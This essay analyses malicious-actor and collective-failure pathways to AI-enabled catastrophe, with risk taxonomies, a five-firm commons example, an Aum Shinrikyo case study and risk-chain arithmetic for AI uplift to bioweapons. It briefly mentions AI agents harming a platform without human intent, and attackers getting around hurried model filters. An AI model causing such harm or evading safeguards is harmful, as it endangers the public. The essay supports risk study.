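# Malicious actors and collective failure as pathways to AI-enabled catastrophe

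## Two ways an AI-enabled catastrophe could come about

An AI-enabled catastrophe is a disaster in which artificial intelligence plays a substantial part and which causes mass death or a lasting breakdown of social and political order. None has happened so far. The exact threshold is partly a matter of convention. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples, while legal definitions set much lower thresholds.

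In the *malicious-actor pathway* to catastrophe, a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to cause serious harm. For instance, a terrorist group might use a chatbot to get past the hard steps in making a pathogen. In *collective failure*, the harm results from the combined actions of many parties, none of whom intends it. Several companies might each shorten their safety testing because their rivals have done so, or thousands of businesses and ministries might gradually hand decisions to software, each step seeming sensible, until people have little say left.

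These cases differ in whether anyone intends the harm and whether stopping one party could prevent it. Both are true of the terrorist group, and neither is true of the companies that shorten their tests. Some cases meet only one of these conditions. If a single laboratory lets a dangerous organism escape, nobody intended the harm, but that laboratory could have prevented it. Most people would call this an accident. In a war the harm is deliberate, but it may be more than any one government can stop.

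*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that where many people have access to a powerful technology, a single one of them is enough to cause devastation. Police who arrest one plotter prevent that plotter's attack but leave the others at large. The expected harm from attacks is the number of attempts, multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds, multiplied by the average harm of a success, so an arrest removes one attempt without changing the other two factors. Still, any particular catastrophe caused by a malicious actor has a culprit whose removal would have averted it. The paper describes a race between AI developers differently, as pressure that could drive everyone to deploy unsafe systems although this is in nobody's interest.

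### Who takes part, and what they know

Dividing harms into intended and unintended is too coarse for some purposes, since people may foresee a harm they do not want. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) includes the distinction between foreseen and unforeseen harms in a grid for classifying risks. The paper covers human extinction from any cause, and considers how people could interrupt the process by preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, or being resilient enough for some to survive. The grid, which concerns prevention, sets aside natural risks such as asteroids and sorts the rest by how many people it takes to trigger the harm and by what those people know and want.

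| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen, not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Unseen risk: a new technology has an effect that its makers did not expect | Accident risk: an engineered pathogen escapes despite precautions | Malicious risk: a small group sets out to do widespread damage |
| **Many people** | Latent risk: builders use asbestos for years before anyone knows that it causes disease | Commons risk: countries fail to act together on global warming | Conflict risk: wars and genocides |

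The malicious-actor pathway falls mainly in the malicious-risk cell, and also in the conflict-risk cell when the attacker is a state. Collective failure covers the latent-risk and commons-risk cells. In the sense that matters most for AI, a *commons risk* is a foreseen harm that each party contributes to because it keeps the benefit of doing so while everyone shares the harm.

The risks are sorted this way because each type needs different prevention. Against malicious risks, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors suggest work against extremism, along with technical and institutional innovations. Accidents call for failsafe designs, operating routines and perhaps insurance that makes the risk-taker pay in advance. For unseen and latent risks, they recommend regular scanning for new hazards and organisations in which warnings reach the people who make decisions. Commons and conflict risks stem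 from coordination problems, so they require national or international cooperation.

The grid has two weaknesses when applied to AI. The first is that it is based on the number of people involved, and the authors put the boundary between "few" and "many" at roughly a hundred thousand to a million people. A handful of AI companies could fall below that line and still be unable to coordinate. For collective failure, the number of independent decision-makers seems to matter more than the number of employees. The second weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is conflict risk. Most parties to a war do harm only as a means to something else, and they often fail to reach an available settlement that would leave everyone better off. A war can therefore involve deliberate harm and still have the structure of a commons risk.

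### The last link of the causal chain

Intent already separates many of the cases, but the best-known argument for also asking whether stopping one party would prevent the catastrophe comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most discussion divided AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories tend to cover only the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The causal chain is often much longer, which gives governments more places to intervene.

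Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as designed. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the two authors acknowledge, so the case illustrates the mechanism they have in mind but is weaker evidence that it is common.

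Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore ask whether changing one agent's behaviour would sharply reduce the chance of harm. It would in the cases people imagine when they think in terms of misuse, where the change is to a malicious individual's motives or access, or in terms of accidents, where an engineer is more careful. In many situations, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, such a change would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. *Structural risk* is risk that arises from the incentives and environment in which actors choose, so that changing one actor's behaviour barely alters it.

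AI and the environment in which it is built and used influence each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing the environment is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and feel pressed to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. The environment also shapes how people build AI. In early 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They worried that a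 jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

The Uber case is a useful example partly because the test does not give a single clear answer. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might well have saved that life, so the answer to the question about one party is arguably yes for this crash. The answer is closer to no for the rate of such crashes across an industry under the same pressure. Anyone applying the test has to specify whether they mean the single event or the rate, and that distinction becomes hard to draw for catastrophes that could happen only once.

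### Five firms and a shared cost

An example with invented numbers shows how a group can cause a loss that every member foresees. Each of five firms could release a product without a costly round of tests. Doing so earns the firm 3 but causes damage of 10, which the five firms share equally, at 2 each. If only one firm does this, it nets 3 − 2 = +1, while the group nets 3 − 10 = −7.

If a firm expects some of the others to act, each of their actions lowers its payoff by 2 whatever it decides, and its own action still adds a net 1.

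| Other firms that act | Result for a firm that acts | Result for a firm that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −4 |
| 3 | −5 | −6 |
| 4 | −7 | −8 |

Acting is better by 1 in every row, so a firm that looks only at its own result will act whatever it expects the others to do. If all five act, each gains 3 but bears 5 × 2 = 10 in damage and finishes at −7, compared with 0 if all five had abstained.

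If one of the five firms stops, total damage falls from 50 to 40. The four that continue improve from −7 to −5, but the firm that stopped drops from −7 to −8, which gives its board a reason to reverse the decision. By contrast, stopping a saboteur who would do damage of 50 in a single attack reduces the damage to zero. A charge of slightly more than 1 on each action would change the firms' behaviour, but only if all five have to pay it. This is roughly why the remedies for collective failure tend to be rules and agreements that cover everyone.

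Spreading information may not be enough. If the firms knew about the gain of 3 but not about the damage, this would be a latent risk. Telling them about the damage would turn it into a commons risk, but each firm would still gain a net 1 by going ahead. Group size also matters. With three firms instead of five, each would bear a third of the 10, or about 3.3, which is more than the gain of 3, so each would lose by going ahead.

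The example simplifies real cases by assuming that the firms decide once, cannot bind one another, and do damage that adds up. Firms that deal with one another repeatedly can reward restraint or build a reputation for it. And if the damage occurred only when all five acted, any one of them could prevent it by abstaining, so the case would no longer be structural.

### A decision tree built on accountability

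In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) first ask who is accountable and only later consider intent. They use fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers place the event they want to avoid at the root and divide all the ways it could happen into an exhaustive set of branches. Here the root event is AI technology causing harm on the scale of a society. Five yes-or-no questions follow, nearly all about the technology's creators.

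1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the case is one of **diffusion of responsibility**.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact is **bigger than expected**, as when something leaks from a laboratory or other people repurpose a research prototype.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the outcome is **worse than expected**: a popular product creates problems and partly solves them for its own users only.
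4. Did they intend harm? If not, this is **willful indifference**, in which creators in pursuit of profit or influence knowingly let the harm happen as a side effect.
5. Were the creators primarily state actors? If not, the result is **criminal weaponization**, for example for terrorism. If they were, it is **state weaponization**, in war, civil war or law enforcement.

The question about a unified group comes first, so no one has to identify an intention behind a harm that no single person or group caused. Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility a hedge against gaps in the other five types, which all assume creators with a common purpose. Their examples of it are the 2010 stock market "flash crash" and a fictional "production web", a set of fully automated companies that trade with one another until people can no longer shut them down. They acknowledge that covering every case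 does not make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case.

The tree separates cases that the word "unintended" groups together. A company that knows its product is making people ill and sells it anyway does not want them ill, but it is hard to class it with a company that had no idea. Willful indifference also resembles commons risk. In the example of the five firms, every firm foresees the damage and accepts it, and the case is collective only because no firm could avert most of the damage alone.

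The tree is awkward to apply to general-purpose AI because its questions are about a system's creators. Suppose a law-abiding company sells access to a chatbot and a terrorist uses it to plan an attack. Only the terrorist intends harm, so the questions, read literally, lead to one of the types in which things turned out bigger or worse than expected, or to willful indifference if the company foresaw the danger. Criminal weaponization fits best where criminals build or adapt a system themselves. Anyone studying the malicious-actor pathway therefore has to ask about the user's intent as well as the developer's.

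### Capability, intent and execution

A case with an attacker can be taken apart further. A *threat actor*, meaning a person, group or state that intends harm, has to pass through three stages:

- *Capability acquisition*: getting the knowledge, materials, money, people and tools that an attack requires.
- *Intent*: forming the aim of doing serious harm, and keeping to it.
- *Execution*: carrying out the attack against a real target, without being caught or failing at the last step.

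Intent can come before or after capability. A sect might decide on mass murder and then recruit chemists, while a trained biologist with a laboratory and an AI subscription already has much of the capability and might turn to violence years later. General-purpose AI probably makes the second order more common, because millions of people acquire it for ordinary reasons. Monitoring suspicious purchases can achieve less in such cases, since the person may have little left to buy.

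Counterterrorism specialists already use similar divisions. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* (2023) considers a group's intent, its capabilities and its access to chosen targets, and holds that a group may have some of these without the others. Large groups concentrated in one region have had the intent and the capability for very harmful attacks. Scattered networks of radicalised individuals may find it easier to reach a target but have less skill and less commitment to large-scale harm. *Show and Tell*, an article based on a survey of 30 practitioners, academics and private-sector specialists, treats a network's interest, capabilities and attack planning as separate things that can each advance. *Indicators of terrorist intent and capability* (2015) makes a finer division, splitting the period before an attack into seven phases based on seven cases of home-grown jihadist groups and individuals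 in three Western countries between 2004 and 2007. The number seven deserves no special weight, because the sample is small, covers only one kind of terrorism and includes no cases involving AI.

AI developers ask related questions when they model misuse threats. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this work as looking for concrete and plausible ways in which threat actors could cause severe harm, and asking what the system can do, who might use it and what they would do with it. Analysts are interested in *uplift*, which is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, from having the AI system compared with having only the tools available without it. *Safeguards* are a developer's measures to stop or detect harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. They mostly affect capability and execution. For example,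 a filter can withhold a protocol but does little to change an actor's wish to use one.

The stages can be broken down into a *risk chain*, the ordered steps an attacker must complete, each with a probability of success given the steps before it. A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one indispensable step. Such a step is hard to find in a collective failure. The five firms need no dangerous capability beyond their usual business, and none of them has a plot for investigators to uncover. Chin similarly prefers "risk modeling" to "threat modeling" because the latter implies a threat actor, which some AI risks do not clearly have.

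### How published classifications treat intent

*The AI Risk Repository*, a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has the broadest count of how much attention each pathway gets in the literature. For the March 2026 version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and coded those with enough detail by cause, intent and timing. They classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The original documents left intent unclear for the remaining 30% or so.

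The Repository counts a risk as "intentional" if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which covers much more than wanting to hurt someone. A firm that knowingly pollutes to save money would qualify, and so would an AI system that pursues a harmful goal of its own, since the coders recorded separately whether a human or an AI was the cause. The share of risks with a malicious human behind them is therefore presumably below the 35% coded as intentional. The figures also count entries in publications and don't measure how likely or severe the risks are. Slattery and his colleagues add that they did not do all the coding in duplicate and have not tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes.

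Collective failure is harder to find in the database, partly because it has no single heading. Competition between developers and failures of governance are subdivisions of socioeconomic and environmental harm, a domain that more than three quarters of the documents discuss in some form. Risks from interactions between AI systems are a subdivision of another domain, and only 7% of the frameworks include them. This suggests that people who list AI risks have mostly had a single system or a single culprit in mind, but it does not show that risks from interacting systems are small.

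The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, sorts AI risks into three groups. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, including crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the report has sections on two of these, effects on labour markets and on human autonomy. It describes the groups as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. It treats competitive pressure on developers mainly as an obstacle to managing the other risks, because developers may put speed ahead of caution. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose AI, which can include deliberate attacks.

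A newer scheme groups risks at the top level by impact rather than intent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions with contributors from several other countries, has five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. This grouping is useful for setting priorities, and the writing group considers the first three areas the most pressing today. It is less useful for tracing causes. The catastrophic area includes both loss of control over autonomous systems and the proliferation of dangerous capabilities, so a disaster that somebody planned can fall into the same category as one that nobody wanted.

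Chin handles such overlaps by describing each risk along seven dimensions instead of sorting risks into categories. One dimension is intent, and another is whether the harm comes from a single agent or from the interaction of several. Chin describes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as intentional and single-agent. Treating the two dimensions separately leaves room for mixed cases, such as the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which AI agents (systems that carry out series of actions with little human direction) did harm that no person intended.

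The two pathways can be analyzed separately, but they interact in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives misuse and competition separate mathematical expressions, each with four inputs. Three of the inputs are the same, but only the expression for competition includes a term for deployment or competitive pressure. The expressions are schematic and yield no probabilities. The paper also warns that a variable missing from an expression can still be relevant, since competition may weaken safeguards. For example, a developer hurrying to match its rivals may release a model whose filters a determined attacker can get around. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a variant without rivalry, in which one research team publishes a biology model because it hopes to save lives. If even one team judges that the benefits outweigh the danger, the model becomes available despite any other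 team's decision to withhold it, and anyone who later wants a weapon starts with more capability.

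## Aum Shinrikyo: intent and money without enough capability

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that tried to kill large numbers of people with biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. The sect had firm intent, far more money than most terrorist groups and several years to work, yet it killed far fewer people than it wanted to. AI played no part in these attempts, but the reasons they fell short are relevant to how much an AI system might help a similar group today.

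The fullest inside account is *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about the biological programme before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the chemical weapons, which had killed people. The 2011 account relies heavily on what convicted people remembered more than a decade later, and some technical questions remain open.

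### How the intent formed

The sect grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. As early as 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only members would survive, and finally that the sect should hasten it. Bleek traces this last change to Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

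By then members had killed people for more ordinary reasons. A follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in late 1988, and Asahara had the body burned in secret because he feared attention from the authorities. When a friend of the dead man tried to leave the sect a few months later, members killed him. In November 1989 they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and infant son.

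Roughly a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out these crimes and the later attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons plants, probably often without knowing their purpose. Each crime made the next one easier for the insiders and, because it implicated them all, made it harder for them to leave. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who took part in the lawyer's murder, told Danzig that he had gone to Asahara in anguish afterwards. Asahara shut him in a small cell for a month with videos of his own preaching. As Danzig recounted to VICE, Nakagawa said he never looked back after that, and that his only regret while in the sect was that he felt no remorse.

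### Money, staff and equipment

By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh puts its net worth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. It could openly buy most of what it wanted. Olson reports in *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* that the sect built its chemical production plant with equipment bought over the counter.

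Aum also recruited scientists, although most were young and inexperienced. The head of the biological programme had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine, followed by doctoral studies in virology. The chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the sect had better laboratories than his university.

Specialists disagree about how good Aum's biological weapons team was. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses the sect's impressive resources and dedicated personnel, and infers from its failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism is harder than many people had claimed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, says that the team had almost no expertise that applied to the organisms they chose. The disagreement is mostly about which expertise counts as relevant,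 because the head of the programme knew a good deal about viruses but the sect had him work on bacteria.

Aum spent a lot of its money on projects with no prospect of success. Members travelled to Serbia to look for plans of earthquake machines in the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla, and took an interest in space mirrors several miles across. They bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium for a nuclear bomb. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the nuclear and chemical efforts, blame unchecked fantastical thinking, constraints imposed by the sect's ideology, and capricious leadership.

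### What the sect carried out

In spring 1990, Aum members drove trucks around the Tokyo area and released what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. The sect already had reason to doubt the product, which had shown no effect on mice. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but did not become ill.

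The sect dismantled its weapons facilities later that year and returned to biological weapons in 1992, this time concentrating on anthrax. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records a trip to Congo in October 1992 to look for the Ebola virus. In 1993 the sect released its anthrax material in Tokyo several times and made another attempt with botulinum toxin. Some birds and pets may have died, but as far as anyone knows, no people were harmed. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to get groups like his to waste their time.

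The sect then focused on chemical weapons, which it had pursued in parallel. It made small amounts of several agents and larger amounts of the nerve agent sarin. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto in an attempt to kill judges hearing a case against the sect. Eight people died, one of them in 2008, and more than 500 were injured.

During the morning rush hour on 20 March 1995, five Aum members released sarin on five subway trains converging on the government district in central Tokyo. Counts of the dead range from 12 to 14. Counts of the injured range from about 1,000 to 6,252, presumably because some include everyone who went to a hospital. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts this as the third sarin release within a year, and one attempt in 1994 had failed.

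By the highest counts, the two attacks killed 22 people, far fewer than the millions of deaths that Chin gives as an example of catastrophe. The sect could probably have done more harm, though. Danzig and colleagues judge that its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack showed. The sect carried out that attack partly to disrupt a police investigation, so it could not freely choose the timing.

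### Why biology failed and chemistry partly worked

Bleek thinks Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme most likely never obtained an organism that could do harm. Even if it had, he expects that the sect would have struggled to grow it, exposed its own members, and made few outsiders ill.

Danzig's explanation for the contrast with chemistry is that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. He gave it at the launch of his study, as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is the Washington research institute that published the study.)

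*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives the example of biologists who say that cells "look happy" and can recognise the look without being able to explain it. People usually learn such skills by working beside someone who already has them, often for many months. The skills also tend to be specific to one organism, so when a group fails with one and switches to another, as Aum did more than once, it loses much of what it has learned.

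Her best evidence comes from state programmes. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed a new weapons institute with leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn the work even with training from experienced weapons scientists. American veterans told her that their programme, which started from nothing, took about two decades. A Soviet plant received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but could not produce the weapon until a team of the designers came to help.

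In an example from physics, Soviet researchers reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that were so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making up the results. After the Cold War, a Russian scientist visited a British laboratory and demonstrated his team's method, which involved greasing a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal grease. That detail can be explained in a sentence and was tacit only in the sense that nobody had written it down. Still, the British scientists needed about a year of practice to match the results, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they persisted because they had seen that it was possible.

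Secrecy makes biological weapons harder to develop. The sect avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because it feared that investigators could trace the purchase, and this probably left it without the material it needed. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge inside it. Managers separate teams to limit what each person knows, so a scientist may not know that a colleague has already solved the same problem. They also appoint people for loyalty. In South Africa's covert programme, a dentist ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to the programme's head.

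Aum's internal organisation caused further problems. Senior figures ran the programmes and even drove the trucks, which kept the number of people involved small, but they also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. A former member quoted by Unseen Japan remembered a haphazard organisation where nobody felt individually responsible or risked losing their job over a mistake. The sect was also hasty, and in 1993 it began mass-producing its anthrax material without evidence that the material could hurt anyone.

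The chemical programme had the same leader, wealth and need for secrecy as the biological one, so bad management cannot fully explain their different results. The chemists had more suitable training, and their materials were more predictable than living organisms. Bad management may still have done more damage in biology, where success depends more on people passing skills to one another.

### Would an AI adviser have changed the result?

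On one reading of this history, the sect lacked expertise that a patient, well-informed adviser could have supplied. It could afford almost anything else. Its virologist needed a bacteriologist, but recruiting one would have meant trusting an outsider with the plan. Using an AI system would have avoided that risk. Asahara could also have asked it whether his deputies' claims made sense, since it would have had no position in the sect to protect.

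Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, and that language models can describe in words much of what a technical project needs to succeed. Their evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 by carrying out difficult chemical syntheses without formal training, and efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise says that language models can help users troubleshoot laboratory work and can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience.

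The Norwegian example supports the argument less than it seems to, because it concerns chemistry, where Danzig would expect a determined person with a recipe to make progress. The man in that example, Anders Breivik, advocated anthrax attacks in his manifesto, and Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he acquired the bacterium or the ability to use it. But he may never have tried, so we can't infer much about whether he would have failed.

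On the other reading, practical skill and management were the barrier, and advice would have changed little. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* observes that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been published for decades, but are difficult to carry out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that new tools create new problems, which only someone with experience can recognise. She compares AI with the uranium centrifuges that Libya bought on the black market, which inspectors later found still in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them. When asked about an assistant that could look at cells in a dish and tell whether they were healthy, she doubted that a machine could ever capture that sort of judgement.

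I find this persuasive as an account of Aum and less so as a forecast.

 

Since she gave the interview, around the start of 2024, leading models have outperformed experts on some tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Unlike a centrifuge, a language model can also answer questions about how to use it. But Aum ignored plain evidence from its own mice that its product was harmless, and its leaders might well have ignored a model's advice too.

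Controlled trials could provide some of the missing evidence, and researchers have begun running them with novices. If untrained people did much better at real laboratory work with an AI system than with a search engine, that would suggest that expertise is the main barrier and that AI can supply it. If AI improved their written plans but hardly changed their laboratory results, practical skill would look more important. Trials provide less evidence about management, because volunteers don't have to evade the police or please a cult leader, so covert programmes are more informative on that question. A group that had competent advisers and failed anyway would support the organisational explanation, while a badly run group that succeeded with written guidance alone would count heavily against it.

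*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after Aum's subway attack, prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. The predicted attack did not happen, perhaps because such attacks are very hard or because few groups attempt them. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and release airborne biological weapons or anthrax, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001, which is too few to estimate how often an attempt would succeed.

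### The warnings that authorities missed

Whatever limited the sect's capability, its intent left traces for years before the subway attack.

| Date | What came to light | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | The killing of a lawyer who opposed the sect, with his family | Police established who was responsible only about six years later |
| Autumn 1990 | Fraud in the purchase of land for a new compound | Police arrested three leaders but did not know that a chemical weapons plant was under construction there |
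| 1993 | Neighbours' complaints about a foul smell from a sect building | Police took samples, which nobody tested until after the subway attack |
| 1993 | Members arriving in Australia with mislabelled chemicals | Customs officers confiscated some of the chemicals and let the members go |
| June 1994 | The sarin attack in Matsumoto | Police treated a survivor who lived next to the release site as a prime suspect |

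After the Matsumoto attack, some commentators hinted that Aum was responsible, and one predicted that the next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway. The police were catching up by early 1995. Olson reports that they issued protective gear in the week before the subway attack and raided the sect within 48 hours of it.

Police forces' trouble with jurisdiction and their reluctance to investigate a religious organisation contributed to the delay. The law was also an obstacle. The police had evidence that the sect was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas, according to the columnist David Ignatius's account of the Danzig study on Lawfare.

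Even so, occasional police action disrupted the sect's weapons work more than the police realised. The sect took the 1990 arrests as a sign of a coming raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not return to biological weapons until 1992. Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in programmes like this one. Bleek concludes that a firm response to smaller crimes and failed attacks may prevent larger ones.

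AI could increase or reduce the traces a group leaves. Much of what gave Aum away, or should have, came from its size, including the land, the factories, the smell and the many people involved. A smaller group that used AI in place of some specialists would be harder to notice. But if it used a commercial AI service rather than a model on its own computers, the company running the service could monitor its questions.

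## AI help with a biological attack: the chain of steps in numbers

Aum Shinrikyo probably failed to obtain a harmful organism, and its strengths at other steps could not make up for that. Risk analysts represent this by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step. Much of the argument about how dangerous AI help would be depends on which of those probabilities the help changes.

In symbols, the expected harm from a year's attacks is N × P × H: attempts, times the probability that one succeeds, times the average harm of a success. For a risk chain of k stages,

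P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is conditional on success at all the earlier stages. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this formula to biological and cyber risks. As they point out, the product is exact when the probabilities are conditional in this way, and the stages need not be independent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can give a badly wrong answer if each one isn't conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 0.4 chance of passing each of two stages, while the other half have a 0.02 chance at each. The average chance at each stage is 0.21, and 0.21² is 0.044. The true chance of passing both stages is the average of 0.4² and 0.02², which is 0.080. It is nearly twice as high because most of the groups that pass the first stage are competent. Anterola and colleagues deal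 with this by estimating the probabilities separately for each kind of attacker.

Some stages offer more than one route. An attacker who can try two routes, with chances a and b, fails only if both of them fail:

P(stage) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

This version assumes the two outcomes are independent. Anterola and colleagues think acquisition and delivery have this form, and that an analyst who treats either as a single obstacle will underestimate P.

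### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical attacker might have a 0.5 chance of producing a workable plan, a 0.2 chance of then acquiring what the plan calls for, a 0.05 chance of then producing the weapon and a 0.3 chance of then delivering it. These numbers are made up. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of success, P, of 0.0015, or about one success in 670 attempts.

| Change | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Delivery | P | Multiple of the original |
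|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 1 |
| Perfect planning advice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0030 | 2 |
| Better production | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0075 | 5 |
| A second, equally good acquisition route | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0027 | 1.8 |
| Half as much again at the last three stages | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 0.0051 | 3.4 |

Perfect planning advice only doubles P, because the attacker already had an even chance of a good plan. Raising the probability of successful production to 0.25 multiplies P by five, although production still fails three times out of four. Help at a single stage can raise that stage's probability to 1 at most, so the largest possible multiple is one divided by the current value: 2 for planning, 5 for acquisition, 3.3 for delivery and 20 for production. A developer therefore learns little about P from an excellent score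 on a test of attack planning, unless planning was the stage holding attackers back.

The last row of the table shows that modest help at three stages raises P by more than perfect help with planning does, so looking only for dramatic breakthroughs can miss larger increases in P. The second acquisition route also matters for defenders. If they close one of the two routes, the chance of acquisition falls from 0.36 to 0.2. Blocking an indispensable step therefore stops an attack only if they close every route through it.

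If there are two attempts a year and each success kills 100,000 people on average, a P of 0.0015 gives 2 × 0.0015 × 100,000 = 300 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year the actual number would be zero. If AI raises the probability for production to 0.25, expected deaths rise to 1,500 a year, so AI adds 1,200. If the better odds also doubled the number of attempts, expected deaths would reach 3,000 a year.

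This last effect is easy to overlook, since people rarely attempt what they believe is hopeless. More attempts also raise the chance of at least one success. If P is 0.0015, that chance is about 1.5% with ten attempts and about 14% with a hundred.

N depends partly on who can use the AI system. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm added by AI by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model anyone can use through a public online service. The factor is lower if the developer admits only vetted customers. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's files, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. They call using a single factor a simplifying assumption, since vetting may deter some kinds of attacker more than others.

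### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

A state laboratory has better odds of success than an attacker with few resources. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares the many people with few resources to the handful of actors with many, to find whose attempts matter most. It assumes that an actor's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, from near 0 for the weakest actors to near 1 for the most powerful. It also assumes that power follows a *power law*, meaning that the number of actors falls by a constant factor each time power rises by a constant factor.

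Three invented groups show the result more simply than the full curves do. They are 100,000 weak actors with a 0.1 chance of success at each step, 1,000 middling actors with a 0.3 chance, and 10 strong actors with a 0.9 chance. If every actor tried once, the expected number of successes in each group would be as follows.

| Steps in the chain | 100,000 weak actors | 1,000 middling actors | 10 strong actors |
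|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 300 | 9 |
| 3 | 100 | 27 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

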